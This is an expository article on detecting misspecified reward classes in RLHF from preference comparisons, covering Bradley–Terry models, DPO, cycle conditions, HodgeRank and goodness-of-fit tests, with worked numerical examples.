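# Detecting reward-class misspecification from preference data

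## What does it mean for a reward class to contain the true reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Judges compare pairs of responses, a statistical procedure converts the comparisons into a reward function (a rule that gives every response a number), and further training makes high-reward responses more likely. The procedure picks the reward function from a set called the reward class, which may contain only weighted sums of a few features, or every function that a large neural network can compute. Most theoretical guarantees for RLHF assume that the class contains the true reward, meaning the reward function that governs the judges' choices. A class that does not contain it is misspecified.

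Nobody observes the true reward, so the assumption that the reward class contains it can only be tested on the preference comparisons. Whether such a test can work depends on what the assumption means. It is weaker than the claim that the learned reward is correct, but much stronger than the claim that the fit was good.

### Comparisons and their likelihood

A comparison records only which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The judge picks one of the two answers.

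Someone also has to decide which pairs the judges see. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) analyses a scheme that draws each prompt from a fixed distribution and two responses independently from a reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a judge instead ranked K responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting to the split pairs still converges, though less efficiently than fitting to the whole rankings.

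The standard model of the judge is the Bradley–Terry model. Let r(x, a) be the reward of response a to prompt x. Then

P(judge prefers a to b, given x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The link function here is the logistic function σ, which turns a reward difference into a preference probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, an advantage of 1 gives 0.731, and an advantage of 2 gives 0.881. Other links are possible, such as the normal cumulative distribution function in Thurstone's older model.

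Suppose the data hold n comparisons, and in comparison i the judge preferred aᵢ to bᵢ. The log-likelihood of a candidate reward is

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ)),

and the maximum-likelihood fit is the member of the class with the highest ℓ. Maximizing ℓ is the same as minimizing the average log loss, −ℓ/n. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), then the difference in rewards is θ·(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)), and, as Liu and colleagues point out, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Latham and Moharrami also cap the length of θ. Some cap of this kind is useful in practice, because if the features separate winners from losers perfectly, the uncapped likelihood keeps rising as θ grows and has no maximum.

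### Where reward classes come from

Theoretical work usually assumes a linear class, in which the feature map φ is known and fixed and the learner chooses only the weights θ. For a language model, φ(x, a) is typically the output of the network with its last layer removed, so it can have thousands of features. The survey lists 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

In practice, engineers replace the last layer with a "head" that outputs a single number, then train all the weights, including the encoder's. The reward class is then every function the network can compute at some setting of its weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the features in InstructGPT could change during reward training, and that they hold the features, φ, fixed to keep the analysis simple. Their theorem therefore covers a smaller class than the one engineers use.

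In direct preference optimization (DPO) nobody chooses a reward class at all, at least not knowingly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training objective: high reward, minus β times the divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy π₀. The best policy for that objective is proportional to π₀(a|x)·exp(r(x, a)/β). Turning this round gives

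r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. One can therefore write the Bradley–Terry likelihood directly in terms of the policy and skip the separate reward model. Every policy implies a reward, and a class of policies implies a class of rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this rewriting excludes no reward function, up to that prompt-only term. Their proof allows π to be any policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) considers an actual network, which has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs. The rewards that the network can imply form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions, and the true reward typically lies off that surface. Both results are correct, but the second applies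 to the systems that people train.

### Realizability, and the constant that drops out

A reward class satisfies realizability if some member of it reproduces the true preference probabilities under the assumed link. The class does not have to contain the true reward itself, because adding any amount b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the reward differences, and hence the probabilities, unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) relies on the same fact for a class that may omit the true reward but still contain a shifted copy of it, which is enough to model the preferences.

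The constant matters when the reward is used for more than comparing responses. Latham and Moharrami study policies that must give a protected group at least some minimum expected reward. Shifting that group's reward by b(x) can change whether a policy meets the minimum but leaves every comparison unchanged, so the zero point has to come from outside the data. Comparisons do provide information about scale, because with a fixed logistic link, doubling all rewards raises a preference probability of 0.731 to 0.881.

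Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a linear head on a large pretrained encoder does not establish realizability, because the true reward may still lie outside the span of the encoder's features. The likelihood has a best θ within the cap whether or not any θ is correct. If the encoder maps two responses to the same vector, every linear head gives them the same reward, even if judges regard them very differently. A near-perfect fit to the training data is also weak evidence, because with thousands of features and not many more comparisons, a linear head can often reproduce every training label, even labels assigned at random.

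### The running example

Take one prompt with three responses, of lengths 0, 1 and 2 units. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so judges favor the middle length and are indifferent between the extremes. The learner's reward class contains every function of the form θ × length, where θ is the only parameter to fit. The true preferences and the learner's model both use a logistic link, and each of the three pairs appears equally often in the data.

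| Pair (longer against shorter) | True reward difference | True probability that the longer wins | Probability under the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 1 | 0.731 | σ(θ) |
| 2 against 1 | −1 | 0.269 | σ(θ) |
| 2 against 0 | 0 | 0.5 | σ(2θ) |

The top row requires θ = 1, the middle row θ = −1 and the bottom row θ = 0. No single θ satisfies all three, and adding a constant to the three rewards changes none of the rows, so realizability fails. Adding length² as a feature would fix this, since 2 × length − length² gives the rewards 0, 1, 0. This learner has put a linear head on an encoder that retains only the length of a response. Length determines the reward, but a linear head can't compute it from length alone.

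The learner's expected log loss is lowest at θ = 0, because its slope in θ is proportional to (2σ(θ) − 1) + (2σ(2θ) − 1), and both brackets are negative for θ below 0 and positive above it. The reward at θ = 0 is the best-in-class reward, meaning the member of the class with the lowest expected log loss on the sampled distribution of pairs. It gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. As the number of comparisons grows, the estimate converges to 0 and its confidence interval becomes very narrow, so a careless analyst would report that judges don't care about length.

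### What the guarantees assume

The basic result for linear classes, which Zhu and colleagues state with credit to earlier work, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ⋆ the true weight vector, d the number of features and C a constant. The norm on the left counts errors in proportion to how much the sampled pairs vary in each direction. Four times the data halves the bound. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, drop the linear form and allow a general reward class. Their guarantee concerns the trained policy, whose shortfall against any policy that the data cover well also shrinks as 1/√n. They too assume that the true reward belongs to the class, and they describe that assumption, fairly, as standard.

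Without the assumption that the class contains the true reward, the linear bound is no longer meaningful, because there is no θ⋆ for the estimate to approach. The error then has two parts. Estimation error, the distance from the fitted reward to the best-in-class reward, shrinks with more data. Approximation error, the distance from the best-in-class reward to the truth, is a property of the class. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related setting in which the learner observes noisy rewards. It notes that even with unlimited, noiseless data, the best predictor in the class can still be biased. The paper measures misspecification by taking the largest gap between the true reward and each member of the class, then using the smallest of these gaps. In the running example, if the learner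 can also add a constant, this measure is 0.5 regardless of the number of comparisons.

Extra data can still help, because a learner can use it to fit a bigger class that includes length², which reduces the approximation error. Misspecification can also be too small for anyone to notice. Taken literally, "contains the true reward" is probably false of every class that anyone has fitted.

Under suitable conditions, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the class closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result goes back to Huber in 1967 and White in 1982, and statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure". Gopalan and colleagues show that in DPO, the divergence for each preference pair is weighted by how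 often that pair appears, so the target depends on how the pairs are sampled. In the running example, a collector who sampled only 1 against 0 would get θ = 1, one who sampled only 2 against 1 would get θ = −1, and both would see a perfect fit. Under realizability, the mix of pairs affects how quickly the learner finds the true reward differences but not which ones it finds, provided the pairs cover them.

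Gopalan and colleagues give a three-response example in which the fitted ranking is wrong. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, which they replace with the equivalent 1, 2 and 0. Close to the starting policy, the class contains only multiples of (1, −1, 0). If comparisons of the first response with the third vastly outnumber the rest, the fit matches that pair by giving the first response a positive reward. The second response must then get a negative reward, so it ranks last even though its true reward is the highest. The example assumes unlimited comparisons from a true Bradley–Terry judge, so neither noise nor a shortage of data causes the error.

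### Four faults with the same symptom

In the running example, every θ disagrees with the comparisons because the true reward is not linear in length. An analyst who saw only the disagreement could not be sure that this was the cause. Realizability depends on the link as well as the class, and it assumes that there is a single reward to find, so it can fail for reasons unrelated to the class.

If the link is wrong, a test can reject a class that contains the true reward. If we change the example so that the true reward is exactly the length, with θ = 1, but the judges follow Thurstone's model, the longer response wins with probability 0.841 in both one-step pairs and 0.977 in the two-step pair. A logistic fit that matches the one-step pairs needs θ = 1.67 and then predicts 0.966 for the two-step pair. The gap is small, but with enough comparisons a test will detect it and reject the class.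 Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, avoids the problem by leaving the link unspecified. He shows that if the class of policies contains the best one, each preference probability depends on the prompt and the two responses through a single number, and the learner can estimate the curve from that number to the probability along with everything else. One drawback is that the scale of the reward cannot be separated from the unknown curve.

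There may also be no true reward in any class. If judges tend to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no scores for the three responses can reproduce those preferences, because a would have to score higher than itself. Fitting a reward to the judges' choices still produces scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) offers one way to interpret them when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as a projection onto the nearest set of log-odds that rewards could produce. This projection is a reasonable summary of the data, but it can easily be mistaken for a finding about what the judges value.

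The dataset may also pool several judges who disagree, even though each judge's preferences fit a reward. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that averaging can produce circular preferences even when every individual's preferences are consistent. The remedy is to record who made each comparison, since a richer reward class would not help.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) draws part of this distinction when it compares algorithms, listing separately whether each one tolerates a wrong preference model and whether it tolerates a wrong reward model. Preference data does not separate these two errors, so a test of the reward class is a joint test. Its null hypothesis is that a single reward exists, all the judges share it, the link is logistic, and the class contains the reward up to the prompt-level constant. A rejection shows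 only that at least one of these is false. To attribute the rejection to the class, the tester has to find a reward outside it that does fit, with the link and the pool of judges unchanged. In the running example, 2 × length − length² is such a reward, but with real data there may not be one.

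## What could unlimited comparisons rule out?

Unlimited comparisons would, at best, reveal the exact preference probability for every pair of responses that the judges see. With no sampling noise, an analyst could rule out any model that fails to reproduce those probabilities. Even then, comparisons couldn't test an assumption that is compatible with every possible set of probabilities.

### The cycle condition

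If judges prefer a to b with probability p, the log-odds of a over b are ℓ(a, b) = log(p/(1 − p)). Taking log-odds undoes the logistic link, so in the Bradley–Terry model ℓ(a, b) is simply r(a) − r(b). For three responses to one prompt,

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The same cancellation happens around a cycle of any length. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some reward function reproduces all the probabilities. One such function gives one response a reward of 0 and each other response the sum of the log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it back to the first. The choice of chain makes no difference because every cycle sums to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves this for any connected set of comparisons and adds that the reward is unique up to a constant.

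Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. Each log-odds is log 1.5, or about 0.405, so the three sum to about 1.22. With a logistic link, any reward function would make that sum zero, so no reward function in any class can produce these probabilities.

K responses to a prompt give K(K−1)/2 pairwise log-odds but only K − 1 free rewards, because one reward can be set to 0. The difference, (K−1)(K−2)/2, is the number of independent restrictions. There are none for K = 2, one for K = 3 and three for K = 4. (Four responses contain four triangles, but if the log-odds around three of them sum to zero, so do those around the fourth.) When judges compare only some of the pairs, and those pairs still connect all the responses, the number of restrictions is the number of compared pairs minus (K − 1). Xing applies this to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare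 language models, treating the models as the items instead of individual responses. The 74 compared pairs among 32 models leave 74 − 31 = 43 restrictions. With finite data every sum contains noise, so checking the restrictions takes a statistical test.

Psychologists and economists know the condition through R. Duncan Luce, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Good in 1955. Good proposed that the odds of A over C should equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Luce's choice axiom of 1959 concerns choices from larger sets and implies that the relative chances of two options don't depend on what else is available. Luce and Suppes published the version for pairs, called the product rule, in 1965. Under this rule, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be as probable as the reverse cycle. In the example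 above, the two probabilities are 0.216 and 0.064, and the logarithm of their ratio is again 1.22.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that Luce's 1959 axiom places no restriction on data made up only of pairs. They extend the product rule to choices from any collection of sets, so their result also covers judges who pick the best of several responses, a format that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes alongside pairs and rankings. If all the judges pick the best of the same K responses, the data contain K − 1 free probabilities, and K − 1 free rewards can match them exactly. The data can contradict the Luce rule only if they include choices from at least two different sets that overlap.

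### Violations without circular majorities

The 0.6 example is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the response a majority prefers gets the higher reward, which is a weaker condition than Bradley–Terry. It shows that if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. In its example of a cycle, three equal groups of judges rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Each group is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

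A Condorcet cycle always violates the Bradley–Terry condition, because every term in the sum is positive, but the condition can also fail without a Condorcet cycle. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and judges attend more closely to some pairs than to others. In one version, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, so the majority prefers the higher-reward option in every pair. The log-odds from A to B to C and back to A still sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, and when the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A.

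Changing the link function would not make a reward function fit this example. If r(A) exceeds r(B), then r(A) − r(C) exceeds r(B) − r(C), so under any strictly increasing link, A beats C more often than B does. But the judges prefer A to C with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.88.

In other cases, only the link is wrong. In the variant of the running example with Thurstone judges, the log-odds miss the cycle condition by about 0.42, even though a single reward with the right link explains all the preferences. A nonzero cycle sum therefore rules out a single reward with a logistic link, but only a Condorcet cycle rules out a single reward under every link that favors the higher-reward response.

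How restrictive these conditions are depends on what we assume about judges. Liu, Long and colleagues randomly drew the share of judges holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws gave a Condorcet cycle. The Bradley–Terry condition is an exact equation, so almost all such draws would violate it, many only slightly. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that with at least three judges, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The theorem assumes that judges draw their rankings independently at random and that no response is favored beyond a fixed limit, so it probably overstates the problem for prompts with a few plainly good answers and many bad ones.

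### The gradient part and the cyclic part

A cycle sum shows that no reward fits the data, but not how much of the data a reward could explain. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives a method for measuring this, now known as HodgeRank. The method treats items as points on a graph and draws an edge between any two that somebody has compared. Each edge carries a signed number for the strength of the preference, such as the log-odds. If the items can be scored so that every edge's number is the difference between its two items' scores, the numbers form a gradient flow, named by analogy with vector calculus.

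Any set of log-odds splits into a gradient part and a cyclic part that are orthogonal. Ordinary least squares finds the split by fitting one score per response. The differences between fitted scores are the gradient part, and the residuals are the cyclic part. In Xing's example, the scores are 1.07 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C. The residual is 0.67 for each of A over B, B over C and C over A, and these add up to the cycle sum of 2. In the 0.6 example, the scores are all equal, so the log-odds are entirely cyclic.

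Jiang and colleagues further divide the cyclic part into inconsistency that shows up in triangles and inconsistency that appears only around longer loops, which they call harmonic. Checking the triangles is enough if judges have compared every pair, but not if pairs are missing. Suppose judges compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. These comparisons form a square with no triangles to check, but the loop around the square still imposes one restriction.

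Xing shows that least squares and maximum likelihood nearly agree when the log-odds are small and each pair is weighted by how often it was sampled. The best Bradley–Terry reward is then approximately the gradient part, and its expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the 0.6 example, this formula gives an excess of 0.0206 per comparison, and the exact value is 0.0201. An excess that small is easy to overlook, even though the fitted model captures none of the preferences in the data.

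Changing the mix of pairs moves the gradient part, and the fitted reward with it, but can't turn a nonzero cycle sum into zero.

### One pair per prompt

Everything so far needs at least three responses to the same prompt, which reward-modeling datasets often lack. A response in these datasets typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such data with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

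With one pair per prompt there are no cycles, and an unrestricted reward can fit any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If judges prefer a to b with probability p, set r(x, b) = 0 and r(x, a) = log(p/(1 − p)), and do the same separately for every other prompt. A unanimous preference would need an infinite reward difference, but a large finite one can come as close as anyone likes. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm conclude more generally that without overlapping cycles, every dataset is consistent with the model. Comparisons of one pair per prompt therefore cannot rule out a single reward, whatever the judges prefer.

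There seems to be no published count of public datasets that go beyond one pair, but the descriptions in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), *RLHF Workflow* (2024) and the survey of preference tuning make the well-known ones easy to classify.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Cycle restrictions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, human judges) | 2 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2 (human judges) | 2 | 0 |
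| HelpSteer (human judges) | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| UltraFeedback (judged by GPT-4) | 4 | 3 |
| UltraFeedback, converted to preferences | 2 | 0 |
| CodeUltraFeedback (judged by GPT-3.5) | 4 | 3 |

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback among its four datasets because researchers use them so often. *RLHF Workflow* counts 115,396 pairs and 115,092 prompts in its version of HH-RLHF. A triangle needs three pairs from one prompt, and there are only 304 more pairs than prompts, so at most 152 prompts could contain one. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which would allow 192,000 restrictions, but a widely used conversion removes all of them by keeping only the top-scoring response and a random one of the other three for each prompt.

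Larger sets of responses exist. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons on 300,000 questions, or more than four per question on average. Most come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts with about 900,000 prompts and 4.8 million responses.

The datasets with enough responses for a cycle tend to have labels that can't form one. In SHP-2, a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has the higher score. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and CodeUltraFeedback also start from scores for individual responses. Pairs derived from one list of scores follow the order of the scores, so they are never circular, even if the people or models that gave the scores would have made circular choices in direct comparisons.

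How a dataset pairs its responses can have a similar effect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) considers data in which the preferred response is drawn from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response is drawn independently from another, p₋. The resulting preference probabilities always satisfy Bradley–Terry, with reward log(p₊/p₋). Someone who builds a dataset by labeling a strong model's outputs "preferred" and a weak model's outputs "rejected" would therefore get zero cycle sums even if no judge compared the responses.

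Repeating judgments of a pair doesn't create cycles. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses one dataset with several human ratings of the same pair. More ratings give a more precise estimate of how likely one response is to be preferred over the other, but a restriction is possible only with a third response.

Sun and colleagues suggest having judges also compare responses to different prompts. Two prompts with two responses each normally give two pairs and no restrictions. Comparing all four responses gives six pairs and three restrictions, and it also fixes the constant between the prompts that ordinary comparisons leave free. However, people may not be able to judge sensibly whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

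### What a linear class forbids

If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the data can contradict only restrictions that link different prompts, and these restrictions come from the reward class. The standard way to link prompts is to make the reward a function of features, so that comparisons on one prompt give information about responses to another. Sun and colleagues describe this method, which goes back to Springall in 1973.

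For a linear class, the log-odds of each pair must equal θ·(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)), with the same θ for every pair. If there are m pairs and their feature differences span q dimensions, the class can produce only a q-dimensional set of log-odds, which leaves m − q restrictions. Since q is at most the number of features, a class with 4,096 features has at least 111,300 restrictions on the 115,396 pairs of HH-RLHF. If every prompt has one pair, none of these is a cycle restriction. A linear head on a fixed encoder therefore restricts the preference probabilities even on data that can't contradict the existence of a reward.

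The running example shows both kinds of restriction. Its log-odds are +1 for length 1 over 0, −1 for 2 over 1 and 0 for 2 over 0. Going round the cycle gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so a single reward exists, as it must, since the example started from one. The three feature differences are 1, 1 and 2, all multiples of a single number, so q = 1 and there are 3 − 1 = 2 restrictions. One is the cycle condition, and the other is that 1 over 0 and 2 over 1 must have equal log-odds, because both pairs differ by one unit of length. Their log-odds are +1 and −1, so with exact probabilities the linear class is certainly wrong.

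Now suppose the three lengths follow the 0.6 cycle instead, so that 1 beats 0, 2 beats 1 and 0 beats 2. The equal-log-odds restriction holds this time, but the cycle condition fails. The best θ is again 0, so the learner still predicts 0.5 for every pair. The two cases therefore look the same from the fitted model alone. Someone with the exact probabilities could tell them apart, and would know that adding length² fixes the first case but does not help in the second.

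Spreading the comparisons over several prompts weakens the conclusion. Suppose the pair with lengths 0 and 1 answers one question and the pair with lengths 1 and 2 answers another. The log-odds of +1 and −1 still rule out a reward of θ × length with the same θ for both prompts. But the judges might want a longer answer to the first question and a shorter answer to the second, in which case a reward with a separate slope for each prompt would fit. A reward that is a curved function of length would also fit, and the data don't show which of the two is right.

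### Classes that can represent everything

Each feature added to a class can remove restrictions. With length and length² in the running example, q = 2 and only the cycle condition is left. Some quadratic passes through any three points, so the new class's perfect fit is no evidence that reward is quadratic in length. Adding a fourth response, of length 3, would make that claim testable. If reward is quadratic, the log-odds of preferring each length to the one before must change in equal steps. The first two are +1 and −1, so the next must be −3, which means judges should prefer length 3 to length 2 only about 5% of the time.

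If the class contains every reward function, the only restrictions left are the cycle restrictions, which follow from having one number per response. Such a class is correct whenever any single reward function is, so the data can't test the choice of class separately. The same holds for DPO if the policy can be any distribution that gives every response a positive probability. If the data also have only one pair per prompt, no restrictions remain.

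A real network with a fixed encoder is somewhat more constrained, even if its head is flexible. It must predict a preference probability of 0.5 for two responses to one prompt that share a vector, and equal probabilities for two pairs from different prompts whose vectors match. Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that the true reward depends on a response only through a known embedding. Comparisons with matching vectors could contradict that assumption.

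The theorem also assumes that the reward is a smooth function of the embedding. Smoothness rules out some probabilities if there is a stated limit on how fast the reward can change, because nearly identical pairs must then have similar probabilities. Without such a limit, it rules out nothing on a finite set of distinct vectors, since a smooth function can take any values at those vectors.

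## Do real comparisons fit any single reward?

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether real data depart from a model class by more than sampling noise would plausibly produce. Its null hypothesis is that some member of the class generated the data, and its power is the probability of rejecting that hypothesis when it is false.

The broadest class to test is the single-reward model, which gives each response its own free score and fixes only the link. If no scores fit the comparisons, every reward class is wrong under that link, so a bigger network won't help. If some scores fit, the learner's class may still be wrong, as θ × length is in the running example.

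### Estimating the misfit from half the data

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, built a test that works for any link F that the analyst names in advance, including the logistic and Thurstone's. The analyst splits the judgments of each pair into two halves. The first half gives maximum-likelihood scores ŵ, and hence a fitted probability F̂ = F(ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ) that item i beats item j. The second half measures how far the true probability p is from F̂. If item i wins Z of the k′ judgments in the second half, the test statistic is

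T = Σ [ Z(Z − 1)/(k′(k′ − 1)) − 2F̂·Z/k′ + F̂² ],

where the sum runs over the pairs with k′ of at least 2.

The bracket estimates (p − F̂)², which expands to p² − 2pF̂ + F̂². The observed win rate Z/k′ is an unbiased estimate of p, but its square overestimates p² by p(1 − p)/k′ on average. The first term of the bracket avoids this bias because it is the share of pairs of different judgments in which both favored i, and two independent judgments both favor i with probability p².

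Suppose scores fitted to the first half of the data are equal for three responses, and in the second half each response wins 6 of 10 judgments against the next, as in the 0.6 cycle. The squared gap between 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.01 per pair, but the bracket is −0.017, because six wins out of ten are no evidence against even odds. With 60 wins out of 100, the bracket is +0.008. The split matters because scores fitted to the judgments they are tested on would partly fit the noise in those judgments, making the misfit look smaller than it is.

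A pair with only one judgment in the second half contributes nothing to T, because there are no two judgments to compare and the first term becomes 0/0. No other formula would fix this, since whatever numbers the analyst assigns to a win and a loss, their average is a linear function of p and cannot equal p² for every p. After an even split, a pair needs at least three judgments for two of them to land in the second half. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs, so the test would need 18 judgments for a prompt that typically gets one. If judges saw each pair only once, T is an empty sum and the test cannot run.

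T tends to be positive even when the model is true, because the fitted scores contain errors. The test therefore rejects the model only when T exceeds a threshold proportional to n/k, where n is the number of items and k is the number of judgments per pair. The theory doesn't give a usable constant, so Makur and Singh find one by simulation. They draw random scores, generate comparisons from the model under test, and take the value of T that 5% of the simulated datasets exceed. They also prove error bounds that hold at every point as judgments accumulate, so an analyst can check T repeatedly and stop early.

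### How large a misfit has to be

If judges compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest misfit that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk). Misfit is roughly the root-mean-square gap between the true preference probabilities and the closest ones that any scores can produce. "Reliably" means that the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at most one half, which is a lenient standard. Makur and Singh prove that their test achieves this order and that no test can reliably detect misfit of a smaller order.

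Collecting four times as many judgments halves the smallest misfit that can be detected. Using four times as many items also halves it, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of free scores. When judges compare only some of the pairs, the upper and lower bounds that Makur and Singh prove still agree on how this threshold depends on the number of judgments, k, but not on how it depends on the number of items, n.

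A rate alone does not give the required sample size, but for three responses it is easy to calculate directly. The log-odds in the 0.6 cycle sum to 1.22, and with k judgments per pair the estimated sum has a standard error of about √(12.5/k). A test of that sum at the 5% level needs about 66 judgments per pair, or roughly 200 in total, to detect the cycle 80% of the time. Few developers would pay for 200 judgments on one prompt. Makur and Singh's upper bounds also hold when the comparison graph is disconnected, so an analyst could pool many prompts into one test, provided that each pair has at least three judgments.

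*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, tests only the Bradley–Terry model. Its method is spectral, which means the scores come from a Markov chain that moves between items according to their win rates. It reaches the same order, 1/√(nk), when judges compare every pair, and its analysis doesn't rely on splitting the data. But its guarantees require a comparison graph without bottlenecks and a chain that doesn't spend vastly more time on some items than on others. The later, likelihood-based test removes both requirements and covers other links.

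The 2024 paper also reports that a misfit of order 1/√n is enough to make the Bradley–Terry ranking disagree with the ranking by average win rate. With a fixed number of judgments per pair, the smallest misfit the test can detect is also of this order. So if there are many items, an analyst who cares only about the ranking has some reason to take a passing result seriously.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, reached a much more pessimistic result about testing Luce's choice axiom on a different kind of data, in which people choose from sets of any size. If the data include choices from every subset of n alternatives, any test with a small worst-case error needs at least on the order of √n·2^(n/2)/δ² choices, up to logarithmic factors, where δ is the distance between the true choice probabilities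 and the nearest ones that satisfy the axiom. Adding two alternatives roughly doubles that number. Ten alternatives have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, and a violation could occur in any of them.

The same ten alternatives have only 45 pairs. For pairwise data, Seshadri and Ugander's bound falls to order n/δ². With k judgments of every pair, there are about n²k/2 comparisons, which again puts the smallest detectable δ at order 1/√(nk). The exponential bound therefore doesn't prevent testing on ordinary preference pairs. It would matter to a developer who let judges pick the best response from menus of many different sizes and wanted to rule out violations in all of them.

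Seshadri and Ugander prove limits on tests of the axiom but don't propose a test. Economists had proposed several since 1977, but simulations later discredited them. Some tests often rejected the axiom on data generated to satisfy it, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it on data that violated it.

### Testing for cycles and for transitivity

A more direct approach is to test the cyclic part of the preferences. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) do this for comparisons that have a size, such as the points margin in a basketball game, and treat win-or-lose data as an extension. They fit one score per item by least squares, as HodgeRank does, and sum the squared residuals, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. If the preferences have no cyclic part and the noise is normal, this total behaves like a weighted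 sum of squared normal variables, one for each independent cycle restriction. Simulating that sum gives the critical value.

When the compared pairs form a tree, the scores fit perfectly, so the total is zero and the test can never reject. The test also has no power if nobody compared any of the pairs in the inconsistent triads. Singh and Davidov's power formula implies that, with many items, the smallest detectable cyclic part is of order 1/√(nk). This matches Makur and Singh's rate, although the methods have little in common. Singh and Davidov also extend the test to sparse graphs with many items and at most one comparison per pair.

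In simulations with a fixed set of items, Singh and Davidov's test had much more power than the classical one by Kendall and Smith, which counts circular triads. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that Kendall and Smith worked out the behavior of that count for items so evenly matched that every comparison is a fair coin flip, which is rarely true of real items. In real data from the NBA, the American basketball league, Singh and Davidov found persistent cyclic structure among teams. Once a test has found cycles, the method in a companion paper, *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), locates them by adding cyclic terms for particular triads to the model step by step.

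Other tests check only the order of the preferences. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Every single-reward model with an increasing link satisfies both. Xing's example of unevenly attentive judges satisfies the weak condition but violates the strong one, because B beats C more often than A does.

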